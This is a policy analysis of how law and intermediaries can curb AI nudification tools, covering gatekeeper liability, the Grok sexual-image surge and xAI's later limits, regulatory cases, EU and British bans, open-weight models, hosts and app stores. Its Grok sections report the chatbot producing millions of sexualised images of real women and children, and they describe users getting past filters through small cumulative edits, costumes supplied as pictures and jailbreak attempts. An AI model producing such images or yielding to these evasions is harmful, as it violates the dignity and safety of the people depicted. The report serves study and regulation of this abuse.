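Hamdani argues that reduced penalties can work if the host receives a share of the site's revenue. He calculates that with a 10 percent share and a penalty of no more than $200, the host would choose the careful filter. The host would prefer that filter to the aggressive one, but it would do better still with no filter, an option his calculation leaves out. With his other figures unchanged, no penalty would lead the host to choose the careful filter unless its share exceeded about 22 percent. At a 50 percent share, any penalty between $500 and $1,000 would work. Reduced penalties may therefore suit an app store that takes a large commission better than a host on a flat fee or a payment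 provider that keeps a few percent.

Lichtman and Posner think this kind of argument misstates the problem. In any competitive market, a seller earns little from one more customer, and a company can raise its price to capture more of what its service is worth. The host that lost $30 on each customer could charge $30 more, and people who value the service at $500 would probably pay. They think the real problem is that internet users also benefit other people, such as friends and merchants, who do not help pay for the service. They would address this with a tax break or subsidy and keep the liability. They note that restaurants also bring customers to neighbouring shops, but nobody proposes to stop enforcing the health code against restaurants for that reason.

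However, Hamdani (2003) points out in *Gatekeeper Liability* that a higher price can drive away harmless customers and leave the harmful ones. If the host charges $30 more, a hobbyist who would pay at most $25 more will leave, while an operator who earns thousands of dollars from fakes will stay. Harmful customers then make up a larger share of the host's customers, which raises its liability per customer and may force it to raise the price again. Liability can still reduce harm overall if it also leads the host to screen its customers.

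Competition limits excessive blocking only a little. Customers could switch to a host that removes less, but few know a host's policy when they sign up, and they care more about price and quality. In his earlier article, Hamdani suggests requiring companies to notify customers immediately when they remove material, so that customers can explain why it was lawful.

### A scorecard for comparing intermediaries

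Kraakman's conditions and the problem of excessive blocking suggest five things to measure before placing a duty on any kind of company.

| Criterion | What to measure | Strong candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | How many companies handle most of the offending business | A few handle nearly all of it |
| Visibility of the offence | Share of offending customers or items that the companies can recognise at reasonable cost | Most of them |
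| Ease of replacement | Time and money an offender needs to find a substitute | Months of work, or no substitute |
| Lawful use lost | Lawful customers or items blocked for each offending one | Close to none |
| Legal reach | Share of the companies that a court can fine or give orders to | All of them |

A planner should multiply most of these scores instead of adding them, because a very low score on one can cancel high scores on the others. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one kind of intermediary serves 80 percent of nudification sites and can recognise half of them. Courts can reach the companies serving 90 percent of the recognised sites, and 60 percent of the sites that lose the service find a replacement. Acting against this kind of intermediary closes 14 percent of all sites for good. Another kind serves only 25 percent of sites, but it can recognise 90 percent of them, courts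 can reach every company, and only 20 percent of the sites that lose the service find a replacement. Acting against this second kind closes 18 percent of all sites for good.

A planner who knows only the average replacement rate for all sites will probably score a company too low. The operators who are best at hiding from the company are likely to be the best at replacing it too, so those it catches would find a replacement less often than average. Scores can also change after a government acts. If it pressures the few hosts that serve most nudification sites, operators may spread out among smaller hosts or move to countries where courts cannot reach them.

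Some scores are already fairly clear. Hosting is concentrated among a few companies. A search engine can directly affect only part of the traffic, since most visitors reach the busiest sites in other ways. The developer of an open-weight model scores zero on visibility, but it could have acted before release.

The benefits of holding an intermediary responsible should be weighed against the lawful use that would be lost. Curl and Rozenshtein observe that measures early in the supply chain are blunter, because a chip maker knows nothing about the pictures people will eventually make. Companies closer to the harm have more information, but the largest platforms handle so many transactions that even a low error rate affects millions of lawful ones. If a company with 10 million customers wrongly blocked one in 1,000 to stop 100 nudification sites, it would block 10,000 lawful customers, or 100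 for each site.

A planner may have to choose between a company that can act precisely and one that a court can reach. According to a review on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars discuss recent work, American copyright law, for example, mostly limited the duty to stop infringement to companies that could do so "surgically, with minimal collateral effects." Many of those companies were beyond the reach of American courts, so copyright owners turned to payment companies. The courts at first considered payment companies too far removed from the infringement to be held responsible, unless they had colluded in it or encouraged it.

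### Objections on grounds of fairness and private power

Making a company pay for what someone else did can seem unfair. Curl and Rozenshtein raise this objection for an open-source model that people build into hundreds of applications, whose developer may have had nothing to do with a particular misuse. The objection is stronger under strict liability, where even a careful company pays, than under a negligence rule, which holds a company responsible only for failing to take a reasonable precaution of its own. But if neither the offender nor any company pays, the whole loss falls on the victim, who is usually the least able to prevent it.

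Existing law does not reliably match duties to the seriousness of the harm. Spier and Van Loo attribute the stricter American rule for copyright partly to the influence of Hollywood and its allies. No comparably strong industry opposed the technology companies when Congress passed section 230. As a result, film studios had a federal right to have copies of their work removed decades before women had a federal right to have fake nudes of themselves removed.

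Gatekeeper liability also lets companies decide, without a trial, who may publish or trade. The Center for Democracy & Technology's *Shielding the Messengers* (2012) argues that such liability harms free expression, privacy and innovation, because companies become less willing to carry users' material and have to monitor what people do. In *The New Gatekeepers*, Van Loo (2020) sees private enforcers as a promising tool for regulators short of money and staff, but warns that a poorly designed system would create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority."

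Companies already have much of this power. Anthropic banned 11.4 million accounts in six months, mostly without a court's involvement. The legal scholar Tushnet argues that American law favours internet companies over both the people who speak through them and the people harmed by that speech. She suggests that if the law does not hold these companies responsible for unlawful speech, it should at least consider deterring them from interfering with lawful speech.

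In Hamdani's photograph example, such a deterrent could work by making the outside host pay the site's owner for each lawful picture it removed. If the payment were more than about $111 per picture, the careful filter would become cheaper for the host than the aggressive one. American law instead protects companies that remove lawful material in good faith, under both section 230 and the copyright safe harbour, so they lose little from wrongful removal beyond the occasional customer.

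## Acting against developers and operators of AI tools

A web host can only withdraw its service from a nudification site, but the people who build or run the tool may be able to change what its model does. Their power to do so varies. The developer of a hosted model, such as xAI with its chatbot Grok, receives every request and can make the model start refusing requests to undress people overnight. The operator of a nudification site could do the same, but its whole business is undressing people, so a government usually has to shut it down. The developer of an open-weight model can act only before release, because afterwards the copies are on other people's computers.

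### How Grok came to post millions of sexual images

Grok is the best-measured case of a hosted model making intimate fakes, because it posted its pictures in public. xAI introduced an image generator with a "spicy mode" for adult content in the summer of 2025, according to Euronews (2026), and added image editing on X in December. On 31 December Elon Musk, who controls xAI, shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini. *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) reports that Grok posted 311,762 images in the nine days before that, and more than 4.4 million in the nine days from 31 December.

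How many of these images were sexual depends on the definition. Conger and colleagues at The New York Times ran 525,000 of them through two AI models, one that looked for women and one that looked for sexual content, and then checked a selection by hand. They estimate that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised pictures of women. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British non-profit, classified a random sample of 20,000 images and estimated 65 percent, or about three million. Its count included men and children, and anyone in underwear or swimwear. Neither figure is a count of offences, since some users will have edited pictures of themselves.

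CCDH's sample contained 101 sexualised images of children. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* gives the total for the eleven-day period as 4.6 million images, and scaling the sample up to that total produces the estimate of 23,000 sexualised images of children. Because the sample contained so few cases, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000 through chance alone. Mistakes in judging age could widen that range.

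*@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit* (Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou, 2026) suggests that the scale was due to how easily users could make and publish fakes on X. Someone who wants to publish a fake normally has to find a tool, upload a photograph, generate the picture in private and then post it somewhere else. On X, a user could do all of this by replying to a woman's photograph with one sentence. *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026), by the European non-profit AI Forensics, describes a sample in which about half of Grok's images showed people in minimal attire. AI Forensics also found that 95 percent of the posts that mentioned Grok were replies to someone else, so the woman in the picture would often have seen the result.

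### What xAI's limits changed

X restricted image generation to paying users on 8 or 9 January (sources differ), and Conger and colleagues report that output fell significantly. On 14 January the company announced that Grok would no longer edit real people into revealing clothing for any user, paying or not.

AI Forensics found that the share of Grok's images on X showing people in minimal attire had fallen below 10 percent by 13–14 January. Most of that drop must have come before the announcement could take effect. Either xAI had already begun tightening its filters, or the users willing to pay wanted different pictures. The new filters also had gaps. Grok mostly ignored requests for bikinis but still put women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions also did not cover xAI's separate app and website, where people could still make sexual images in private.

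Part of the restriction also depended on location. DW reports that xAI blocked users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear in places "where it's illegal". This is some of the better evidence that the law influenced xAI, because a company responding only to public anger would have had little reason to limit the block to those places. But users can get around the block with a virtual private network. Just Security's *Grok, Deepfakes, and the Collapse of the Content/Capability Distinction* adds that a user in a permissive country can make a fake of a woman in Britain, where it can circulate within minutes, and argues that xAI should have applied the block worldwide.

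The Institute for Strategic Dialogue counted over 428,000 public posts from November 2025 to 1 April 2026 that asked Grok to change a woman's clothes or appearance. Most came between the end of December and 11 January, and the number fell to about 33,000 in February and 15,000 in March. The count covers requests rather than the images produced. Requests also fell as media attention faded, so users may have lost interest for reasons unrelated to the filters.

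Fontana and colleagues checked the pictures and found that Grok was still complying with requests for intimate images of real people, though the institute had the impression that it had stopped. From 19 February to 27 March, they used ten research accounts to visit Grok's page of replies at random times and collected about two million conversations. Grok had generated an image in 51,477 of them, of which 50,041 could still be analysed. An AI model picked out 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for an intimate image of a real person and received one. A researcher checked these by hand and confirmed 1,526, or 3.05 percent of the analysable conversations. In 57 of the confirmed cases, the user claimed to be the person in the picture, and excluding those gives 2.94 percent.

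| Period | What researchers counted in Grok's public output | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 25 Dec – 1 Jan | Images of people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) | 53% |
| 31 Dec – 8 Jan | Sexualised images of women (Conger and colleagues) | At least 41% |
| 13–14 Jan | Images of people in minimal attire (AI Forensics) | Under 10% |
| 19 Feb – 27 Mar | Image conversations with a confirmed intimate fake (Fontana and colleagues) | About 3% |

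The definitions differ, so the fall from 41 to 3 percent is only a rough measure. The two AI Forensics figures are more comparable and imply that the share fell by at least four fifths within three weeks. The number of images also fell. This measure required no arrests, and few others against this kind of abuse have had so large an effect so quickly.

The remaining 3 percent shows why it is hard to build a filter that catches everything. Users often reached a sexual image through small edits, such as opening two buttons of a shirt or making the fabric sheer. About 60 percent of the confirmed conversations included a request for more revealing clothes, and 42 percent included a request to remove clothing or increase nudity. In 28 percent, the user asked for a particular costume, typically by attaching a picture of it. A filter that checks only text would miss an outfit supplied as a picture,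 and one that checks each edit separately would miss small edits that together produce a sexual image. Some cases are also subjective. When three researchers labelled the same 200 conversations, their agreement was substantial but not complete, and they disagreed partly about whether a picture was intimate.

A few users were responsible for much of what remained. The 1,526 cases came from 839 accounts. The nine most active accounted for 20 percent of cases, and the 170 accounts with more than one case accounted for 56 percent. X could have prevented up to a fifth of the confirmed cases by suspending nine accounts, if their owners didn't open new ones. The January restriction to paying users makes offenders easier to identify, because they leave a payment record, and means that a suspension costs them money. Louk reports that critics of the restriction called it putting abuse behind a paywall.

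No comparable count exists for xAI's app and website, where the pictures are private. *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports that an investigation in June 2026 still found explicit fakes of famous women on Grok.

### What the regulators have done about Grok

xAI imposed its main limits within two weeks of the surge. Regulators have moved far more slowly. Ofcom, the British communications regulator, opened a case against X on 12 January 2026. On 3 February it decided that xAI itself was outside its jurisdiction, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), and two weeks later it announced an audit in which its staff would test X and Grok from accounts of their own.

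Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) describes the case as of 14 October. Ofcom had narrowed it to X's duties on illegal content, including intimate images and child abuse material, and had not yet issued the provisional notice of contravention that must come before any penalty. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10 percent of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in the worst cases a court can order internet providers to block the site. By then the investigation had produced one change, after Ofcom found that accounts with no proof of age could sometimes see pornography on X and X corrected this at once.

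The European Commission opened its own case in early 2026 under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. The case was still undecided on 3 December, according to *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026). Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X has filed mentions Grok, and that one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She concludes from the legal and technical ties between X and Grok that Grok is either part of X or a related system, and that X should have assessed it in either case, though X may argue that Grok is a separate service.

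California's attorney general began investigating xAI on 14 January and sent it a cease-and-desist letter later that month. He had not announced any results when Louk's article appeared. Victims have also sued.

The threat of penalties may have hastened xAI's limits, since Ofcom opened its case two days before the announcement of 14 January. But public anger peaked the same week, so the two effects are hard to separate. Deterring other developers depends on the expected sanction, which eleven months without a fine from Ofcom or the Commission will have done little to raise. Precautions are not especially expensive. According to internal documents cited by Vergnolle, Grok's safety team had two or three members for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users. A fine of even 1 percent of revenue would probably cost a company of that size more than an adequate safety team.

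### Suing the operators of nudification sites

A nudification site has no other product, so a court order to add safeguards would amount to an order to close. In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney sued 16 of these sites on behalf of the people of California. Louk, who works for the same office, reports that the sites received over 200 million visits in the first half of that year. The suit relies on the state's unfair competition law and alleges violations of state and federal laws on revenge pornography, child pornography and deepfakes.

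Most of the 16 sites have since gone offline, though a site can go offline because its owner has moved it to a new address. Two operators agreed to shut theirs permanently in settlements in May and December 2025. These are good results for one city office, but they did not shrink the market. The 16 sites had averaged about 33 million visits a month, while the ten busiest sites that the Institute for Strategic Dialogue found averaged 54 million from December 2025 to February 2026.

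Operators seldom depend on a single site. The institute examined 28 sites closely and found at least 12 groups whose sites seemed to share an operator, because they used the same icon in the browser tab. Nine addresses led to one server and had identical icons. Another operator ran two sites with similar names and three promotional accounts, each for a different audience. A plaintiff who sues over one address leaves the rest of the group running. These traces are easy to collect, so an investigator should look for them before filing and name every site in the group.

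Operators have a strong financial reason to come back. One site claims to have paid over $2.6 million in commissions, at rates of up to 40 percent, to people who referred customers. If that is true, those customers alone spent at least $6.5 million. A court judgment that the operator can ignore does not offset revenue on that scale.

Jane Doe, the New Jersey teenager whose classmate made fake nudes of her, sued a company in the British Virgin Islands in October 2025. San Francisco had named the company's site 14 months earlier. Her claims rest on state and federal laws against child sexual abuse material and on invasion of privacy. Louk thinks the immunity in section 230 may not cover a site that advertises undressing, because the site helps to create the picture. Finding someone to pay will probably be harder than making the legal case. According to her complaint, the people behind the site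 use false names and addresses and take payment through third parties.

Legislatures have since made such suits simpler. California amended its law in 2025 to make nudification sites expressly liable and to let the attorney general and city and county attorneys enforce it. Unlike Doe, a public office can spread the cost of tracing an operator over thousands of victims.

A regulator can sometimes get an operator to leave a country without a trial. Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, took action against one provider of nudification services, and the provider withdrew from the country. This makes it less convenient for an Australian schoolboy to create a fake nude, and he may not bother to look for another tool, but someone in another country can still upload an Australian girl's photograph.

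### The European and British bans on tools

The European Union has gone further and banned the tools themselves. Since 2 December 2026, nobody may sell, supply or use an AI system in the EU that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. The ban also covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material. Lawmakers added the ban to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, in July.

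Köver (2026) explains in *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will* that the ban also applies to general image generators and chatbots, unless their technical safeguards are good enough to stop users from making sexualized deepfakes. Without such safeguards, the ban covers the part of the system that produces them. A company therefore has to show that its safeguards work, even if most of its customers use the tool for harmless purposes.

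Deciding how well safeguards must work is difficult because none stops everyone. Louk cites research in which about 20 percent of attempts to talk a model out of its restrictions succeeded, in 42 seconds on average. If each attempt independently had that chance, someone who tried five times would have a 67 percent chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.8⁵). If the provider suspended accounts after three refusals, the chance would be 49 percent per account. Those attempts were not specifically about intimate images, but the calculation suggests that a regulator should test what a persistent user can get, not only whether the model refuses the first request.

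Another difficulty is that a model cannot determine consent from a photograph. Fontana and colleagues could not either, and relied on how users described the person shown. A general image editor can avoid the problem by refusing to undress anyone. In the study's data, this would have blocked little lawful use, because only 57 of the 1,526 users' requests (4 percent) came from people who presented themselves as the person shown. A site that exists to undress people could instead require a live camera picture and compare it with the upload, but it would lose most of its customers.

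Violations can cost up to €35 million or, for a company, up to 7 percent of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*. National authorities enforce the ban together with the Commission's AI Office, and people can complain to them or go directly to court. In Germany, the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, enforces the ban and reportedly received more than 40 new posts for its work on AI. The Commission has published draft guidelines on how the ban applies and is taking comments until 8 January 2027.

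*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis, 2026) describes an audit by the publication Indicator as the ban took effect. Nine of the ten most-visited nudification sites were still accessible from Germany and Italy that morning. The sites had drawn 6.3 million visits from the EU in October, out of more than 38 million worldwide. Their main precaution was to have users tick a box or click through a warning to confirm that they had consent.

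The auditors uploaded a realistic picture of a woman or man who does not exist, to avoid abusing a real person's photograph. None of the ten sites rejected the picture because of its content. Eight began undressing the figure without payment, and six showed a nude result for free. These results make it unlikely that the sites have a working safeguard, but they do not prove a violation, because the ban protects identifiable people and the test picture showed no real person. Mantzarlis suggests giving regulators full access to how the sites process pictures, or legally protecting tests that use real photographs donated for the purpose.

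Observations from a single morning are weak evidence of what the ban will achieve, but they do show that few large operators left in advance for fear of the fines, despite months of notice. An operator with no office or bank account in Europe may reasonably expect to pay nothing. The ban is more likely to affect companies that have something to lose there, such as xAI. Vergnolle doubts that a new prohibition was the best response to a scandal that existing law covered, and the unfinished case against X supports her view. But the Digital Services Act regulates platforms, whereas the new ban also covers standalone apps and websites, where Grok's restrictions were weakest.

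Britain had a similar gap. The Online Safety Act applies to a chatbot only if it lets users interact, offers search or produces pornography, so many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*. In 2026 Britain added a criminal offence that covers nudification tools. A criminal offence puts the people behind a company at risk as well as its assets, which is useful when operators keep no assets in the company. Some of those people may be in Britain, since one of the busiest sites has a company registration at a residential address in England.

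### Why nobody can recall an open-weight model

Closing a nudification site does not remove the model it uses. These sites typically run on open-weight image models such as Stable Diffusion and Flux. At least two of the ten sites in Indicator's audit sent photographs to a model they labelled as Qwen, a family of open-weight models from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Once a developer publishes a model's parameters, anyone with a copy can run the model without the developer's involvement. If the developer later discovers a problem, it can take down the original and publish a safer version, but people who prefer the old one can keep it and pass it on. Louk's example is Stable Diffusion 1.5, from 2022, whose training data inadvertently included intimate images and child sexual abuse material. People retrained it on pictures of their choice, and nudification sites spread from 2023.

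Safeguards distributed with a downloadable model don't last well either. Users control the software, so they can delete a filter that runs alongside the model. A user with some technical skill can often train the model further to reverse the developer's efforts to make it refuse or forget something. Louk recommends that developers be able to disable their models remotely. This could work for a model that has to contact a server, but someone who has the parameters can generally run them with other software that never contacts one.

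Further training has become easy enough for hobbyists. With a method called low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a user trains a small add-on file and leaves the original model unchanged. A handful of photographs is enough to teach a model to reproduce a particular person's likeness. *Deepfakes on Demand* (Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt, 2025) reports nearly 35,000 downloadable likeness models on model-sharing sites. Of these, 96 percent depicted women. On average, people had downloaded each model more than 400 times.

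The people who share these files are a more promising target than one would expect from their numbers. Someone who uploads a model of a named woman has an account, and the file is evidence of whom he meant to depict. Most of the files were on a few sites, which can delete them in bulk and sometimes do so under pressure from payment companies. Deletion does not affect the copies people already have, but it stops newcomers from finding one in seconds. A man who wants a model of his neighbour would have to make it himself whether or not sites delete files, since nobody else is likely to have published one.

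Developers can also leave harmful material out of the training data, since a model has trouble producing what it was not trained on. DeepNude, an early undressing tool, worked only on women because its makers had trained it only on pictures of women.

Leaving all nudity out of the training data would limit a model in the same way, but nudity is easy to add back because pornography is plentiful online. Once one person retrains the model and shares the result, everyone else can download it. Filtering therefore delays misuse, and delays it longer if model-sharing sites remove the retrained versions quickly.

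### Whether developers should be liable for misuse

The case for holding developers liable is that they decide what goes into the training data, which safeguards to add and whether to publish the parameters, and nobody can make those decisions for them later. Just Security compares models with consumer products. Explosives have legitimate uses, but the law does not allow manufacturers to put them in household goods. On this view, a model's lawful uses do not excuse its developer if the harmful use is foreseeable and severe and proportionate controls would reduce it.

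This argument is strong for hosted models, whose developers can add controls without taking the model away from other users. It is weaker for open-weight models, because the only reliable control may be not to publish them. Withholding them would also prevent lawful uses, including work against the abuse itself. Fontana and colleagues used Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, to find the fakes on X. They ran it on their own computers to avoid sending thousands of intimate images to an outside company. Nudification sites apparently run partly on models from the same family.

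AlgorithmWatch, a German organisation that studies the social effects of automated systems, warns against making open-source developers liable for every conceivable misuse by others. It expects this to paralyse independent research and leave the market to the few large companies that already dominate it. A company with lawyers and insurance can bear a small risk of an enormous judgment, whereas a university group probably can't. The objection is much weaker if developers are liable only for failing to take reasonable precautions, because even a small group can filter its training data with existing tools.

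Developers can also argue that one more release adds little risk when similar models are already available. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ten developers have each published a model that can make fake nude images of real people, and that offenders do $1 million of harm a year with each model. If one developer had withheld its model, most of its users would have switched to another, and total harm would have fallen by perhaps $50,000. If each developer pays only for the harm it added, victims recover $500,000 of the $10 million total. They recover the full amount if each developer pays for all the harm its own users did, but each then pays $1 million for a release that added $50,000 of harm.

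Neither rule is satisfactory, but the example shows that liability would do most good when applied to the first developer to publish a new capability, who adds far more risk than the tenth. Stability AI was close to being first when it released Stable Diffusion. Still-image generators are already public, so a strict rule for them today would mostly burden developers whose models give offenders nothing new. Video is at an earlier stage. Open-weight video models have appeared, but a developer whose next model is clearly more realistic, or needs much less computing power, can't plausibly claim that offenders already had an equivalent. Before publishing, the developer could offer the model as a hosted service for a few months and see what people try to do with it.

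The EU's rules meet part of AlgorithmWatch's objection. If someone deliberately modifies an open model, for example by removing its safeguards, the law treats the result as a new system and makes that person liable for it. This also gives the original developer a reason to include safeguards, since liability can't pass to someone else for removing safeguards that never existed. But the person who removes them is often an anonymous hobbyist with few assets, so a victim seeking compensation from him faces much the same problem as one trying to find the man who made the picture.

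## Placing duties on hosts, app stores, search engines and social platforms

Nobody can withdraw an open-weight model once it has been released, but a business that sells pictures made with one still relies on ordinary companies for a web address, a server and a way to reach customers. The table shows what each kind of company can observe about a nudification tool, what it can take away, and how the operator can respond.

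| Company | What it can observe | What it can withdraw | How the operator can respond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host or delivery network | The site's pages and traffic | Storage, fast delivery, protection from attacks | Point the same address at another company's servers |
| Domain registrar | The address and the buyer's contact details, which may be false | The address | Register a new address and tell customers |
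| Search engine | Public pages and what people search for | Listings and adverts | Rely on links and returning customers |
| Social platform | Posts, links and advertisers' accounts | Posts, accounts and adverts | Open new accounts |
| App store | The app at review, the developer's account and sales | The listing | Submit the app again under another name |
| Internet provider | Which sites its customers visit | Access from one country | Register a new address |

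### How few companies serve the sites

The Institute for Strategic Dialogue checked the registration records and server settings of the 181 nudification sites it found. Cloudflare, which delivers web pages quickly and shields sites from attacks, served 104 of them (58 percent). Another 28 (16 percent) used the hosting company Vercel. Namecheap had registered 65 of the addresses (36 percent), while GoDaddy and Cloudflare's registrar had each registered about 12 percent. Some operators run several sites.

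Two companies could therefore interrupt almost three quarters of the sites. The effect would depend on how long operators need to replace those companies. The institute warns that operators can migrate quickly, because most sites use standard web software that a developer can reinstall elsewhere. It expects lasting results only if providers coordinate, and little from one-off takedown requests.

If an operator needs one day to move a site, and each new provider takes 30 days to notice what the site does and drop it, the site is offline about 3 percent of the time. If moving took two weeks, it would be offline 32 percent of the time. Providers can get much the same result by noticing sooner, although they cannot make moving slower. If they told one another which sites they had dropped, and the next provider acted within two days, a site that moved in one day would be offline a third of the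 time.

Some services the sites share are poor places to intervene. Google issued the encryption certificates for 58 percent of the sites, but an operator can get a free replacement from another issuer within minutes. About half the sites use Google Tag Manager, a tool for managing the code that measures visits. Without it, an operator would lose some statistics. Tag Manager is more useful as evidence, because sites that share an account probably share an owner.

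### How customers find the sites

The ten largest sites had 161 million visits between December 2025 and February 2026. The institute's breakdown below uses estimates from the analytics company SimilarWeb.

| Route to the site | Share of visits |
|---|---|
| Direct, such as a typed address or a bookmark | 52.5% |
| Unpaid search results | 25% |
| Links on other websites | 16% |
| Social platforms | 3.6% |
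| Display adverts | 2.7% |

If search engines stopped listing these sites, the change would at first affect only a quarter of visits. The effect could grow, because people who type in an address must have learned it somewhere, and direct visits would fall as old customers lost interest and fewer new ones arrived. If all direct visitors first came by one of the other routes, search brought in about 53 percent of them. That share is an upper limit, because analytics companies usually count a visit as direct when they can't identify its origin, which includes many links in messaging apps, and because some people who can't find a site by searching will ask a friend.

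Search engines would have to remove more than the nudification sites themselves. When researchers searched Google, Bing and Yahoo for these tools, the top results included articles, one of them on a crochet website, that recommended particular apps or Telegram bots and linked to them. Recognising what the user wants is easier, since ChatGPT, Gemini and four other chatbots all refused to list nudification apps when the researchers asked.

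Adverts and social platforms together account for only about 6 percent of visits, so a ban on promotion would barely reduce traffic to the largest sites. But a ban would take little effort on some platforms. The researchers found 5,745 links to commercial nudification sites in their sample of posts on X, and 82 percent of them led to two sites. X could quickly block links to both. YouTube sent 1.8 million visitors in three months, more than any other social platform, partly through videos that offered discount codes. YouTube's rules already prohibit links to sexually explicit sites.

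### What happened when courts and police blocked sites

Copyright owners were dealing with sites that move long before regulators of nudification were. British courts ordered internet providers to block The Pirate Bay, a large piracy site, in 2012, 19 more sites in 2013 and another 53 in 2014. *The Effect of Piracy Website Blocking on Consumer Behavior* (Danaher, Hersh and colleagues, 2020) measured the results using the browsing records of a panel of British internet users. Its difference-in-differences design compared people who had used the blocked sites heavily with people who had used them little or not at all.

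Blocking The Pirate Bay alone hardly reduced piracy. Its users switched to other piracy sites, used copies of the blocked one, or got around the block with virtual private networks. Piracy fell after the courts blocked 19 sites, and the sites' former users increased their use of paid streaming services by about 12 percent. An earlier analysis by three of the same researchers found that the 2014 orders cut visits to the 53 sites by 90 percent and the affected users' total piracy by 22 percent.

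This is probably because users who lose one site can switch to another they already know, and only have to search for a new one when every site they know is blocked. A regulator should therefore ask a court to block many nudification sites at once. The busiest site gets over 9 million of the 40 million monthly visitors, so even a perfect block on it alone would leave most of the market untouched.

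Blocks may work better or worse against nudification than against piracy. Some film pirates switched to Netflix, but a man who wants a nude picture of his coworker has no lawful substitute, so he may search harder. But a teenager acting on a whim may give up sooner than someone who downloads films every week. A national block stops only users in that country, and Britain supplied about 2 percent of visits to the ten largest nudification sites.

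Police have tried seizing sites instead of blocking them. In *Booting the Booters*, Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019) studied five years of records of attacks by booters, services that knock websites offline for a fee. They estimated how the weekly number of attacks changed after each police action, allowing for trend and season. Taking down a single booter reduced attacks only briefly. Closing the section of a hacking forum where booters advertised reduced them for 13 weeks. A joint operation in December 2018 that combined seizures with arrests cut them by a third for at least ten weeks.

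Vu and colleagues measured the larger series of takedowns that began in December 2022. More than half of the booters seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, as did all those seized in the second wave, typically within two days. But the returning sites had 80 to 90 percent fewer visitors at their new addresses. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent after the first wave, recovered within about six weeks, and hardly changed after the second.

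The operators moved to new addresses as quickly as the institute expects nudification sites to, but most of their customers did not follow. The number of attacks soon recovered, so many of those customers presumably went to competitors. Seizing an address therefore hurt its owner far more than it reduced the trade as a whole.

The same should hold for nudification sites, which get over half their traffic from direct visits. An operator dropped by a host can keep the site's address, and customers may notice only a short outage. But if a registrar suspends the address, every bookmark stops working and the site loses its place in search results. A planner who can approach only one company should therefore usually choose the registrar. Suspension works best when registrars can act against many competing sites at once, because customers then have fewer places to go.

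MrDeepFakes, the best-known forum for sexual deepfakes, closed permanently in May 2025. Its members had shared videos of celebrities, taught one another how to make them and taken paid commissions. The closing notice said that a critical service provider had withdrawn for good and that lost data made it impossible to continue. The forum's main assets were its archive and its members, and both are hard to rebuild. A nudification site would lose much less if a provider withdrew, because its main asset is software that the operator can reinstall.

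How much the provider's decision mattered is also uncertain. The notice did not name the company, journalists were close to identifying people behind the forum, and Congress had passed the Take It Down Act a week earlier. Demand also persisted. Between December 2025 and March 2026, the institute collected over 7,600 posts about intimate deepfakes from the message board 4chan. On one section of the board, 43 percent of the posts were requests for someone to make a fake.

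### The record of the app stores

App stores look like a better chokepoint than hosts. Apple and Google run the only two stores most phone owners use, are within reach of American and European courts, and inspect apps before listing them. Both companies prohibit nudification apps, but researchers have found such apps in both stores throughout 2026.

In January, the Tech Transparency Project, an American watchdog group, found 55 nudification apps on Google Play and 47 in Apple's App Store, and each company then removed more than two dozen. For its second investigation, *Dangerous by Design*, the group searched both stores for seven terms, such as "undress" and "face swap", and tested the first ten apps that each search returned on pictures of AI-generated women. About 40 percent of the apps could show the women nude or scantily dressed. Both stores also ran adverts for such apps among the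 search results, and their autocomplete suggestions led to more of them.

The third investigation, the Tech Transparency Project's *How Apple and Google Make It Easy for Kids to Access Nudify* (2026), used four accounts registered to a 13-year-old boy to search a longer list of 14 terms, and examined the first 15 results for each term. The accounts could access 135 different apps. The table lists these counts alongside searches by the Institute for Strategic Dialogue.

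| 2026 | Researchers | Apps found | Removed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | Tech Transparency Project | 55 Google, 47 Apple | Over two dozen by each company |
| March | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | "Numerous" in both stores | No figure |
| April | Tech Transparency Project | 20 of 49 tested on Google, 18 of 46 on Apple | 7 by Google, 15 by Apple |
| June | Institute for Strategic Dialogue | None with the same search terms | – |
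| October | Tech Transparency Project | 135 in the two stores together | 6 by Google, 25 by Apple |

The June and October results seem to conflict because the researchers used different search terms. By October both stores blocked searches for "nudify", "undress", "deepnude" and "deepfake", but the apps still turned up under ordinary terms such as "AI photo editor". In June the institute concluded only that the stores had acted against apps openly sold for undressing people. That is progress, since a boy who types "undress" now finds nothing, but someone who knows that a face-swap app will do the same job can still get one.

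The October count also uses a broad definition. EconoTimes' *Teen Test Accounts Reached 135 Sexualized Image Apps on Apple, Google Stores* (2026) reports that the count includes apps that can put a woman in a bikini or lingerie, and that the group did not say how many could produce full nudity. Apple objected to calling some of the editing apps nudification apps.

This matters for the investigation's best-known figure, that the 135 apps made $3.9 billion. The analytics firm AppMagic estimated everything the apps have earned worldwide, including from ordinary edits such as removing a stranger from a holiday photo. The apps in the April investigation had earned $122 million. Sales for undressing people can't have grown 32-fold in six months, so most of the difference must come from the wider search, which brought in popular editing and video apps. The 135 apps had 5.5 billion downloads, which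 also suggests that most customers wanted them for other purposes.

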